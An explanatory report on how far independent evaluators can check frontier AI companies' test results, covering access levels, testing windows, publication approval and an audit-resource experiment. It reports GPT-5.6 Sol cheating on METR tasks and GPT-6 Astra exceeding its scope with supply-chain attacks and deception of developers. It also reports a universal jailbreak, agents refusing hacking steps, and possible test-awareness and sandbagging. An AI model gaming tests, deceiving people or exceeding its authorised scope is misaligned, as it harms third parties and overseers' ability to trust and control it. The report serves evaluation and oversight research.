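# Independent researchers' access to frontier AI evaluation data, and how soon they can check it

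## What it takes to check a company's AI evaluation from outside

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google test their frontier models before release and publish some of the results. Buyers, insurers and governments rely on those results, although the company ran the tests, chose what to publish and keeps most of the records. Outside researchers try to check the results, but how much they can check depends largely on what the company lets them see and how early.

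An evaluation is a set of tasks that a tester presents to a model, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. Some evaluations measure what a model can do, such as write software or find security holes, and others look for unwanted behaviour, such as lying. Companies report the results mostly in a system card, a document about a model's tests and safeguards that usually appears on the day of release. They often give a result as a single figure. For example, a company might report that its new model passes 62 of 100 programming tasks.

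### What lies behind the 62

A benchmark is a fixed collection of tasks with a method of scoring, and testers often choose only some of the tasks because running them all costs too much. SWE-bench, a well-known test in which a model repairs faults in real software, has 2,294 tasks, and a full run can cost thousands of dollars per model, according to Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*. They object to running a subset only when authors don't mention it. The invented benchmark has 108 tasks, and eight of them are missing from the company's count.

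The tester also wrote a prompt, the text that tells the model what to do, and fixed settings such as how much the model may reason before it answers. More reasoning generally raises the score. For tasks with many steps, the model also needs a scaffold, which is software that turns its output into actions, such as opening a file or running a program, and feeds the results back. *Messier* (2026), a collection of records from such tests, defines an agent as a model together with its scaffold, so the score belongs to the pair. Moghadasi and Ghaderi began their study after finding that two teams using different scaffolds had reported scores about ten points apart on the same benchmark, for nominally the same model. They spent an afternoon with both reports and still could not tell which one to cite.

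A score can also depend on how many attempts the model gets at each task. If a model solves a task with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* = 0.275 and *k* = 3, this is 0.62. "Passes 62 of 100" could therefore describe a model that solves 62 tasks on the first try, or one that fails almost three-quarters of its attempts but gets three at each task. *ReplicationBench* (2025), which tests whether agents can reproduce astrophysics papers, gave seven models three attempts at each paper, and every model's best attempt scored well above its average.

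Each attempt leaves a transcript, or log, which records the prompt, the model's answers, the commands it ran, their output, and data such as times and error codes. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of what a reader can learn from these logs. The researchers set agents 40 hacking tasks, with ten runs each, and the scores were lower than they expected. In the low-scoring transcripts, they found agents that had refused to take key steps, often calling them too dangerous. A pass/fail rule counts a refusal as a failure, so the score probably understated what the model could do.

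A grader turns the answer into a pass or a fail. It may be a program that runs tests on the model's code, or a second AI model with a marking scheme, and either can be wrong. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports cases of scores that were too high or too low. Some agents passed by copying the fix from the software's version history, and a scoring bug lowered the result of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16 percent.

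Finally, someone decided how to treat attempts that produced no score. In *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines* (2026), a study of agents that write prediction programs, 23 of 180 attempts had no score because the agent's program stopped with an error before it wrote any predictions. The study reports how those 23 affect its summary figures, and the researchers kept the transcript, every program and the scores for each attempt.

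Few publications let a reader trace a score this far. Moghadasi and Ghaderi rated twelve benchmark papers from 0 to 1 on how much each discloses about tasks, scaffold, settings, cost and failures. The eight papers on agents averaged 0.38, and the four on older question-and-answer tests averaged 0.66. One person did the scoring in a single pass, so the numbers are rough. A high rating means only that a reader could find out what the testers ran.

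### Recomputing, rerunning and testing anew

The easiest check is to recompute the figure from the company's records. It requires a list of every attempt, the transcripts and the scoring rule, but no access to the model. In the invented case, the outsider finds 108 attempts on the list, including eight that crashed and that the company left out of its figure. If those eight count as failures, the pass rate is 62 of 108, or 57 percent. Had all eight passed, it would be 65 percent. Rerunning the 100 published tasks would give about 62 passes and would not reveal the omission, and testing the model on new tasks would be unlikely to reveal it either. The check works only if the company kept the crashed attempts and handed them over, because the error can't be found from the other 100 transcripts alone.

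Rerunning the test requires the same tasks, prompts, scaffold and grader, and above all the same model. A company saves many versions of a model during training, called checkpoints. Suppose the company tested a checkpoint from some weeks before release, and later training meant to make the model safer also made it worse at programming. The company's records are complete and show 62 passes on the 100 tasks, but an outsider who runs the tasks three times on the released model gets 43, 44 and 46. Chance is a poor explanation for a gap that wide. If the attempts are independent and the average is 62 passes, the standard deviation between runs is at most √(100 × 0.62 × 0.38), or about five tasks. A newly designed test would not have revealed the mix-up, because there would be no earlier score to compare with its result.

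Even so, the gap is only a reason to investigate further. The International Network's guide warns that a provider may serve a model in a degraded form, such as a compressed one, and an outsider who doesn't know this may blame the company's test for a difference caused by how the model was served. In its report on third-party assessments, the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, calls this kind of check replication testing and concedes that a near-identical model and full documentation are often hard to get.

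Now suppose that the tasks and their solutions had been on the internet for a year and the model had learned them in training. The records still add up, and a rerun gives 62 again, but the model passes only 38 of 100 new tasks of similar difficulty. Designing a new test is the most demanding check for an outsider, who needs the model, people able to write good tasks, and time. Testing for dangerous skills may also require a version of the model with fewer safeguards, so that refusals aren't mistaken for inability. The result is also the easiest for a company to dispute, because it can always say the new tasks were harder. One way to check that claim is to give both sets to an older model that finished training before the original tasks appeared. If the older model does equally well on both, the company can't blame the lower score on harder tasks.

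The checks can also conflict with one another. To let outsiders recompute or rerun a test, a company has to share its questions, and once those are public, the next generation of models may train on them. The International Network therefore recommends keeping questions or answers private where contamination is a concern. Canadian government guidance, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, likewise lets evaluators withhold details that would undermine a test or help someone misuse a model. Some secrecy is therefore defensible, but it is hard to see how these reasons justify withholding the number of crashed runs.

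### What an outsider may see and say

Specialists sort access to a model into three levels. With black-box access, the evaluator sends inputs and sees outputs, much as a paying customer does. With white-box access, the evaluator can also examine the model's architecture, its weights (the numbers set during training) and its activations (the values it computes while running). Grey-box access lies between the two and may include some activations, or the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words.

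Papers differ on where one access level ends and the next begins. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) places a model's written reasoning under grey-box access, while *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) allows for it under black-box access. Records of past tests belong to none of the three levels, and Brundage and colleagues list them separately as "outside-the-box" access. In the invented case, a researcher with the complete weights but no logs would never have found the eight crashed runs.

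A company that grants more than public access usually wants the outsider to sign a non-disclosure agreement, a contract to keep what it learns confidential. The agreement can protect trade secrets and hazardous details, but it can also give the company a say over what the evaluator publishes. According to Brundage and colleagues, evaluators almost always work under separately negotiated, confidential contracts, and regulators and the public rarely see the terms. Several of the paper's authors work for evaluation organisations and know these contracts first-hand, but their employers would also gain from more auditing.

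### Who the outsiders are

Academics need no invitation to test a product that is already on sale, and the company's testing budget doesn't pay their salaries. But they work on the company's platform and under its rules. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) describes a review of seven AI developers, none of which offered comprehensive protection to outside researchers. The companies' terms of service often prohibited adversarial testing, and researchers who tried it risked losing their accounts or being sued. The paper therefore calls for a safe harbour for good-faith research.

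Non-profit evaluators include METR, which studies how well models carry out long tasks on their own, and SecureBio, which tests what models know about biology. Philanthropy has helped fill the funding gap for independent assessments, though Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls that money unpredictable. METR says it takes no payment from AI companies. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that METR does get access to unreleased models and free use of products, and has disclosed that this gives it a reason to stay on cordial terms with the companies. Some of its staff also have close personal relationships with people who work there.

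Commercial evaluators often sell their work to the company whose model they examine. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would supply embedded assessors, who work inside the company with access like an employee's. Accenture already had a separate business relationship with Anthropic, promoting Anthropic's tools to other firms. Enron is a cautionary example from accounting. Before the energy company collapsed, according to Brundage and colleagues, it paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting.

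Government institutes, chiefly the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, are publicly funded, so they don't risk losing clients. But they answer to governments, whose testing priorities change. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, for example, changed its name when it shifted its focus to the science of measurement. At the start of 2026, Brundage and colleagues found that developers still decided whether anyone, even government testers, got access beyond the public product.

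An evaluator can have independent funding and still depend on the company for access or for permission to publish. A reader of an outside report needs to know who funded the evaluator, who provided its access, and whether it needed permission to publish.

### When a check can come

If an evaluation finds a problem during training, the company can still change the training data or method, or stop training. It can also fix a badly designed test, and the Frontier Model Forum considers reviews of test design most valuable at this early stage. But an outsider who tests an early checkpoint may be evaluating a model that the public never uses.

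The test window is the days between an outside evaluator's first access to a nearly finished model and the model's release. During that window, the company can still fix a fault, add safeguards, restrict who may use the model or postpone the release, and then have the evaluator test again. According to Brundage and colleagues, the British and American institutes found safety problems in pre-release models that the developers then addressed before launch. A check that takes longer than the window, as a newly designed test easily may, comes too late to inform the release decision.

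Researchers who have no agreement with the company can start work when the system card is published at release. By then the company has already decided to release the model, but it can still correct the card, and buyers who haven't signed yet can take the correction into account. If the company published its full records that day, an outsider could correct the hypothetical 62 percent figure to 57 within hours.

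After release, anyone with an account can test the model. A company that runs the model on its own computers can still patch it, tighten its safeguards or withdraw it, though it cannot recall weights it has published for download. The longer the publication lag (the time between a claim and the publication of the outside check), the less certain that both concern the same model. Providers sometimes point a model's name at a newer version without telling anyone, which is why Moghadasi and Ghaderi want every report to give the date of the run. An outsider who gets 44 passes three months after release can't easily tell whether the company tested the wrong checkpoint or has changed the model since.

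Investigating an incident, such as an AI agent breaking into a system it had no permission to enter, takes a different kind of work. To learn what the agent did, investigators need the company's internal logs more than new answers from the model. Their findings can't undo the harm, but they can change how the company confines its agents and whom it lets in to investigate. NPR reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are expanding their work with outside evaluators after a series of incidents in which AI systems acted improperly or in ways their developers didn't expect.

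## How long outside testers had before recent model releases

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all let some outsiders test models before release, but they often don't publish how long the testing lasted. Public dates usually come from a sentence in a system card or from the evaluator's own report. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, collects such sentences for models from GPT-4 to GPT-5.5. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, did the research and miclchen spot-checked it, so a date or two may be wrong.

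Most dates in the table come from that list. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model, they come from METR's own log and from OpenAI's launch post of 19 November, *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025). OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) is dated 18 November. METR doesn't say in its report on GPT-5.6 Sol when it first got the model.

| Model | Evaluator | First access | Results or end of testing | Release | Test window | What the evaluator had |
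|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | METR | 3 Sept 2024 | Testing ended 9 Sept | 12 Sept 2024 | 9 days | o1-preview, and the smaller o1-mini from 28 August |
| GPT-5 | METR | 10 July 2025 | Preliminary results 1 Aug | 7 Aug 2025 | 28 days | Checkpoints, with the model's reasoning |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK AI Security Institute | 22 Sept 2025 | No date | 29 Sept 2025 | 7 days | An early snapshot |
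| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | METR | 4 Nov 2025 | Preliminary report 14 Nov | 19 Nov 2025 | 15 days | Two checkpoints, with the model's reasoning |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | UK AI Security Institute | 13 Nov 2025 (start of testing) | Eight days of testing | 24 Nov 2025 | 11 days | A pre-release snapshot |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Apollo Research | 24 Jan 2026 | No formal assessment | 5 Feb 2026 | 12 days | Two checkpoints |
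| GPT-5.5 | SecureBio | 2 Apr 2026 (start of testing) | Testing ended 9 Apr | April 2026 | At least the 8 days of testing | Two checkpoints |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | METR | Not stated | Report 26 June | 26 June 2026, to selected partners | Unknown | Final checkpoint, a "railfree" version, raw reasoning |

Six of the rows have both dates. In order of release, testers had 9, 28, 7, 15, 11 and 12 days. There is no trend in these figures, and six cases from three evaluators and two companies would be too few to establish one. The sample is also selective, because miclchen could list only models for which someone had disclosed a duration. The only Google model listed is Gemini 1.5 Pro from February 2024, which outside groups had for "a number of weeks".

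Some outside testers may have had longer access, but without public dates. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades companies in its AI Safety Index, recorded the longest continuous access that each company had given an outside evaluator before release. It was two to three weeks for OpenAI's GPT-5, three to five weeks for Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and more than five weeks for xAI's Grok-4. xAI gave its figure in its own survey response and did not name an evaluator there who could confirm it. OpenAI's figure is shorter than the 28 days in the table, perhaps because METR's active work on GPT-5 took three weeks. For o3 and o4-mini, released in April 2025, the system card gives 15 days of testing, while METR gives three weeks.

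Evaluators also cannot use the whole window between first access and release for testing. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, received its first checkpoint of Opus 4.6 twelve days before launch but has indicated that it had less time than that to test. The UK institute had three working days with that model. The European Union's code of practice calls at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations of systemic risk, and AEF-1, a 2025 standard for outside evaluations, says that substantially novel systems often need at least as long. GPT-5 just reaches 20 days if every weekday from first access on 10 July 2025 to release on 7 August counts. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had the next-longest window, at 11 weekdays.

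### What happens inside a window

METR had a 15-day window to test GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, according to its unusually detailed log. It received an early checkpoint on 4 November 2025 and a version with visible reasoning the next day. METR then sent OpenAI questions about the model and its training. It received another checkpoint on 7 November and had answers to the most critical questions by 10 November. On 11 November it learned that the newer checkpoint was the final one. On 12 November it learned that a bug might have affected this checkpoint and that it should ideally rerun its evaluations. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November, two days after learning of the bug.

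METR had to leave some things unchecked. It looked for signs of deliberate underperformance in 81 transcripts with visible reasoning, and hoped to cover all its main test runs in future evaluations. It also relied on OpenAI's assurances, for example that OpenAI had not directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning. METR says it did not verify them. It doesn't attribute either gap to the schedule, and more time alone would not have let it inspect OpenAI's training.

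The Opus 4.6 case is a clearer example of how a lack of time can prevent an assessment. According to the system card that miclchen quotes, Apollo gave no formal assessment because it expected that developing the necessary experiments would take a significant amount of time. Apollo could presumably have run its existing tests and published a score. Its decision not to seems right, but Anthropic then released the model without a verdict from Apollo.

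The UK institute's experts found a single method, called a universal jailbreak, that got GPT-5.5 past its safeguards on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied. OpenAI says it fixed this and that its external red-teaming campaigns, in which people attack a model to find weaknesses, confirmed the fix. But the institute could not verify the final configuration, according to *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) in Transformer, a publication about AI. Transformer concludes that the public has only OpenAI's word that the model is safe. The external red-teaming is some evidence that the fix worked, but OpenAI ran the campaigns and reported the results.

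Some tests are slow however skilled the evaluator is. In late 2026 the UK institute had models attack a simulated company network, and GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). An evaluator can start many such runs at once, but if the test needs fixing after the first batch, the two rounds take about 85 hours. That is more than three days, plus the time to read the transcripts and repair the test.

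### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026 METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's strongest model. OpenAI had given METR the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version, apparently one with fewer safeguards. METR could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before answering. OpenAI also shared a setup guide for Codex, its scaffold for coding agents, along with updated answers to a risk questionnaire, other benchmark scores, and reports of internal incidents. METR had far more access than a paying customer gets, but it still could not produce a numerical result it trusted.

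METR wanted to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model has an even chance of success. METR estimates how long each of its software tasks takes a skilled person, lets the model attempt the tasks, and fits a curve to the successes and failures. The curve gives the chance of success on a task of length *t* as 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*), where *h* is the time horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A precise estimate of *h* requires failures on long tasks. If a model appears to pass nearly all the long tasks, the curve reaches one half somewhere beyond the longest task, and the estimate is little more than a guess.

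GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on many attempts. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In some cases the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed a task's secret tests. In another task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same kind of scaffold.

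The result therefore depends on how METR counts these attempts:

- METR's standard method marks them as failures, and the time horizon is then about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours.
- If METR discards them, the estimate is 71 hours and the interval runs from 13 to 11,400 hours, because several of the most informative long tasks have no data left.
- If they count as successes, the estimate is more than 270 hours, far outside the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable.

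Each of these figures is open to a reasonable objection. A model that takes a shortcut might have been able to complete the task without it, so marking the attempt as a failure can understate the model's ability. Discarding such attempts leaves a sample selected by the model's own behaviour. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. METR does not endorse any of the three figures as a robust measurement.

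The problem was much smaller in earlier models. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an automated monitor flagged 27 of 385 runs, and METR's staff read those 27 and judged 14 to be real cheating. Counting the 14 as failures lowered the estimate from about 3 hours 48 minutes to 2 hours 45 minutes. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that the estimate for GPT-5.4 fell from roughly 13 hours to about 6 after human review. The highest estimate was thus 1.4 times the lowest for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and about 2.2 times for GPT-5.4, compared with at least 24 times for GPT-5.6 Sol.

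METR could do more to narrow the gap. It notes that prompts and the wording of instructions can influence how often a model cheats, so it could reword them, close the loopholes and rerun the affected tasks. It could also write more long tasks, since it has few. All of this takes time after the first results are in, and a short testing window may not leave enough. METR doesn't say when its access began, so outsiders can't tell how much the schedule was to blame in this case.

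Although its own measurement failed, METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. It relied on the long-term trend and, to a large extent, on the other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. The conclusion may still be right, but it is less independent than the term "external evaluation" suggests.

METR was also somewhat reassured that OpenAI had caught and reported the misbehaviour. If later models misbehave much less, METR would worry that they had learned to avoid detection. METR thinks no traditional pre-release test, however long, could settle this, because an evaluator would need deep access to the company's internal systems. It had already announced in its November 2025 progress report that it would turn to periodic assessments of whole companies (METR, 2025).

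OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve METR's text before publication. Both sides informally understood that the review covered confidential information, not conclusions, and METR says it changed no conclusion because of it. But METR also discloses that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and therefore warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. OpenAI's summary of METR's work in the GPT-5.6 system card links to the full report and mentions the cheating, but gives none of the three estimates. OpenAI suggests there that the cheating may come from training the model to be persistent.

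### Checks that arrive after release

Evaluators who test a model early don't always publish by release day. METR's reports on o1-preview, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max are each dated the day the model was released, according to METR's *Evaluation reports*. METR published its report on GPT-5.6 Sol the day OpenAI gave the model to what R&D World calls its "trusted partners". But Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, and METR's report is dated 4 April, at least five weeks later.

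The UK institute's report on GPT-6 Astra came out between those extremes. The institute, AISI, tested the model before OpenAI released it on 3 September 2026, and dated its post 28 September, 25 days after the release. When OpenAI announced Astra, it said it planned to open the model to paying ChatGPT users within days of launch.

The institute had put the model in a simulation and given it a security task with a limited scope. In 29.2 percent of runs, Astra went outside that scope and completed a supply-chain attack, planting malicious code in software that others depend on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 percent of runs and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to post comments disputing correct security reviews. It often asked for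 permission first and got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. After the institute rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally carried out a full attack.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gave a more favourable account at release, describing Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. One piece of evidence was a simulation with more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks. Astra received 34 flags for more serious misbehaviour and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73, according to the security company Socket's blog post *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*.

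The two findings are compatible because the tests differed. OpenAI replayed its staff's ordinary work, while the institute used past incidents to build situations in which a model might go wrong, and tested Astra without the classifiers that normally block cyberattacks. The institute's 29 percent figure is therefore not an estimate of how often attacks would occur in customers' sessions. Its main reservation is that Astra may have noticed it was in a simulation and behaved differently as a result. Even so, a reader who saw only OpenAI's comparison would have expected Astra to respect its limits more often than its predecessor, but it did so less often in the institute's test.

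Readers had some warnings in less than 25 days. According to Socket, OpenAI had already summarised the institute's tests in the system card. The company also revised the card after release. On 9 September it added that not observing failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable across settings, and on 22 September it corrected results on a health benchmark that it had run with the wrong configuration.

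The institute published the results of its attack on the simulated network on 1 December 2026, 89 days after Astra's release. Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in every completed run, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The institute had again removed the safeguards, no human defenders were watching, and a configuration mistake in the network gave the models a better starting position than the institute had intended. GPT-6.2 Astra had been out for about two weeks when the results came out, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, a Turkish news report. OpenAI says there that the institute tested a pre-release version and that the public one has stricter safeguards. The institute had expected the test to stay difficult for months, but the two Astra models solved it at the first attempt.

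The 89 days would be quick for an academic journal, but developers can replace a frontier model in less time. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra 69 days after it gave GPT-5.6 Sol to its first partners, and GPT-6.2 Astra followed about 11 weeks later. Anthropic replaced Claude Opus 4.5 with Opus 4.6 after 73 days. Even a fast peer-reviewed paper, published four months after a model's release, would have described a superseded model in all three cases.

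A superseded model is often still in use, and late results on it can serve as a baseline. Both of the institute's studies used GPT-5.6 Sol this way. Versions that share a name cause more trouble, as when OpenAI released a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol in August 2026 while its coding product Codex kept the July version. OpenAI had to distinguish the two by month.

### The argument over longer windows

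One practical reason companies give testers short windows is that the final model exists only shortly before launch. METR received the final checkpoint of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 7 November 2025. If it had insisted on 20 working days with that version, OpenAI could not have launched before 5 December, 16 days later than it did. When a rival may release a new model every ten or eleven weeks, a 16-day delay has a real commercial cost. Each outsider with early access also adds some risk of leaks about the unreleased model.

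Delay can also harm the people a model would help. Before the wider release of GPT-5.6, OpenAI objected to a process that limited the model to selected partners at first while the company worked with the US government. It argued that such a process keeps the best tools from users and from people who defend computer systems. OpenAI was objecting to government control of a launch, not to a month of outside testing, but its argument applies to any delay, though it is weakened by the fact that attackers have to wait too.

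The evaluators' best answer is that much of their work doesn't need the final model. Apollo lacked time to develop experiments, many of which it could have designed on an earlier version. METR had a first GPT-5 checkpoint four weeks before release. Its chief executive, Beth Barnes, told Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown* that OpenAI had given evaluators far more access than usual, and that this and better methods had made the evaluation more meaningful. The access involved more than extra days, since METR's *Progress Report* (2025) also credits the model's reasoning, which METR reviewed with AI, and OpenAI's answers to a checklist. Evaluators would still need a few days with the final model to repeat the most important tests.

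The objection about leaks is easier to answer than the one about competition. METR signs non-disclosure agreements and considers it reasonable for developers to check reports for trade secrets. But a company that delays a release for testing loses ground to competitors that don't, so a minimum testing period would have to apply to all developers.

OpenAI has published two policies on outside testing, and neither promises a minimum period. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), posted the day GPT-5.1-Codex-Max came out, describes three kinds of work: outside laboratories run their own evaluations, reviewers examine OpenAI's methods, and subject experts try the model on tasks from their field. When a test requires it, OpenAI provides early checkpoints, versions with fewer safeguards, or access to the model's reasoning. It offers to pay all assessors, and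 no payment depends on the result.

The same post includes excerpts from OpenAI's contracts, which are stricter than the summary suggests. An evaluator must submit any publication for written approval. OpenAI says it checks for confidentiality and factual accuracy, which is broader than METR's informal understanding, and the accuracy check could easily lead to disputes about an evaluator's conclusions. One excerpt defines confidential information to include all outputs of any model, version or snapshot that OpenAI has not released to the public by the planned publication date. Evaluators often test early snapshots that the public never gets. Read literally, the clause keeps those results confidential even after the finished model is released, unless OpenAI permits publication.

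The May 2026 playbook is mostly about the quality of tests. OpenAI promises to share advice on getting the best performance from its models and to make reasoning traces available where evaluators need them to detect deception. It asks evaluators to include at least one run with Codex, so that a weak scaffold doesn't hide what a model can do, and to check every assessment for cheating, refusals, leaked answers, broken tasks and deliberate underperformance. Following this advice takes longer. In one example OpenAI cites, the UK institute raised the computing budget of a cyber test from 10 million to 100 million tokens, the units of text that a model processes. Performance rose by up to 59 percent and was still rising at the largest budget.

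OpenAI recommends that reports state the number of attempts, the tokens used, the running time and the cost. It does not ask for the date the evaluator first got the model.

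## An experiment on how much access, data and compute an audit needs

Outside evaluators lack information as well as time. METR received a good deal of material for its test of GPT-5.6 Sol, but all of it was either the model's own output or what OpenAI told METR about the model. Neither shows what happens inside a model between the question and the answer, and researchers disagree about how often evaluators need to see that.

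Stephen Casper and co-authors argued in 2024 that black-box access is insufficient for rigorous audits. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert summarise the argument in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), a report for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. Testers can try only a limited number of inputs, and their own assumptions shape which ones they try. If they explain the model's behaviour from its outputs alone, they may get the causes wrong. A limited set of inputs can also miss a backdoor. If a model misbehaves only when a prompt contains a certain phrase, a tester who never types that phrase will see nothing unusual.

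*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* adds that evaluators who can alter a model's internal activations may bring out dangerous abilities that ordinary prompts miss. It also mentions a worry that Apollo Research raised about Claude Sonnet 4.5, which rarely deceived testers. A model may behave well because it recognises a test, and its good answers look the same whether or not that is the reason.

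Companies object that deeper access exposes trade secrets and private data. Black-box access is also easier to give to many independent groups. A co-author of the experiment described below had earlier argued that an audit needs at least black-box access, while other researchers hold that the right level depends on the question. The practical disagreement is therefore about when deeper access is worth these drawbacks.

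Few studies directly compare levels of access. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites two comparisons. In the first, an auditing game, researchers gave a model a hidden objective and had teams look for it. A team with the model's weights and training data found the objective, and a team limited to an ordinary API did not. Because the successful team had both the weights and the training data, the result doesn't show which made the difference. In the second comparison, lie detectors that read a model's internals only slightly outperformed those that read its text.

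### Three proposed levels of access

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* proposes three access levels, AL1 to AL3. Each level sets how deeply evaluators can access the model and how much information they get about it. The levels are meant to match three standards in the European Union's code of practice.

| Level | What the evaluator may do with the model | What the company may disclose | When it might suit |
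|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send prompts and read outputs, sometimes with the model's reasoning; test checkpoints or versions without safety training; switch off safety filters | System prompt, topics left out of the training data, a list of safeguards, brief assertions about internal tests | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | See the probabilities of possible next words and some activations; train the model further on the evaluator's own data | Share of hazardous material in the training data, test methods, sample sizes, performance of safety filters | Large jumps in capability |
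| AL3 | See and change all activations; see gradients, which show how small changes inside the model affect its output; inspect the safety filters directly | Full internal evaluation reports, attack transcripts, a detailed breakdown of the training data | Step changes in capability, or a release decision that depends on the result |

The table puts everything METR could do with GPT-5.6 Sol, including reading its raw reasoning, in AL1, even though that access sounds deep. OpenAI also shared more information than AL1 requires, so the case falls between levels. Hurel and colleagues use the same three levels but put raw reasoning in AL2.

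Because information is tied to model access, the full internal records that would reveal the eight crashed runs in the invented case come only with AL3. A company that refuses AL3 to protect its weights would also withhold records it could have shared at much lower risk.

### A trained probe as the auditor

Goyal and colleagues, from Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, separate the resources that these levels combine. They train a small neural network, called a probe, to do the auditor's job, because they can't hire thousands of human auditors and give each different resources. They choose a property whose true value they know, such as whether a model's reply is a lie. They then train the probe on examples labeled with the right answer and score it on new examples.

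They vary three resources:

- Access, written ℓ, begins with the model's output. The next level adds the numerical scores behind the output, and further levels add hidden layers, the stages of calculation inside the network, starting with the one nearest the output.
- Data, written *n*, is the number of queries the auditor may make, or in the lie-detection task the number of transcripts available to it.
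- Compute, written *p*, is the size of the probe, measured in parameters, the numbers it adjusts during training.

The researchers train a new probe for every combination of access, data and compute, and repeat each combination 64 times with different random draws. This gives a performance *P*(ℓ, *n*, *p*) for each combination. A level curve joins all the combinations with the same performance, as a contour line on a map joins points of equal height.

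A simple example is the lie-detection task, which is scored by AUROC, the probability that the probe rates a randomly chosen lie as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest reply (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The average score was 0.863 with 3,000 transcripts and only the reply text, and 0.871 with 1,000 transcripts and the probabilities the model had assigned to its words. Because these scores are nearly equal, a company unwilling to release the probabilities could offer about three times as many transcripts instead. If extra queries left the score unchanged, no number of them would make up for missing access.

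Goyal and colleagues point out that *P* is only a lower bound, because a better-designed probe might do more with the same resources. Their contour charts, however, overstate what an auditor could achieve. Each point shows the run, out of 64, that scored best on the test data, and a real auditor would have no answer key to identify that run. The lie-detection figures below are averages over the runs.

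### Measuring a fairness gap

The first task concerns classifiers, models that answer yes or no, for example to a loan application. The fairness gap is the difference between the shares of two groups that get a yes:

Δ = |P(yes | group 1) − P(yes | group 0)|

If a model approves 60 percent of one group and 45 percent of the other, the gap, Δ, is 0.15. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers on artificial data, each with five numbers as input. The training rewarded some classifiers for large gaps and penalised others for them, so the gaps varied widely. The probe received between 4 and 100 queries with the model's answers, half from each group, and estimated the gap from them. The researchers measured the true gap on 10,000 separate points.

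More access reduced the probe's average error by only 0.01 to 0.03. Using a larger probe reduced the error by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. For probes with at least 10,000 parameters, more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10.

Extra queries help because they reduce sampling error. If an auditor estimates the gap between two groups' approval rates by subtracting one from the other, the standard error with 100 queries, 50 per group, is at most √(0.25/50 + 0.25/50), or 0.10. With four queries, two per group, it can reach 0.50. The gap is a property of the model's outputs, so access to its hidden layers adds little that a larger sample wouldn't.

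The compute result is less convincing because the audit measures the difference between two percentages, which can be calculated without a neural network. With 100 queries, the main version of the probe had 5,450 inputs, most of them distances between pairs of queries. Even with one neuron per layer, it had 5,457 parameters, and with a budget of 10,000 parameters it had only two neurons per layer. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge these degenerate cases and got similar results from three other ways of presenting the queries. The need for a large probe may still be due more to the probe's design than to what fairness audits require.

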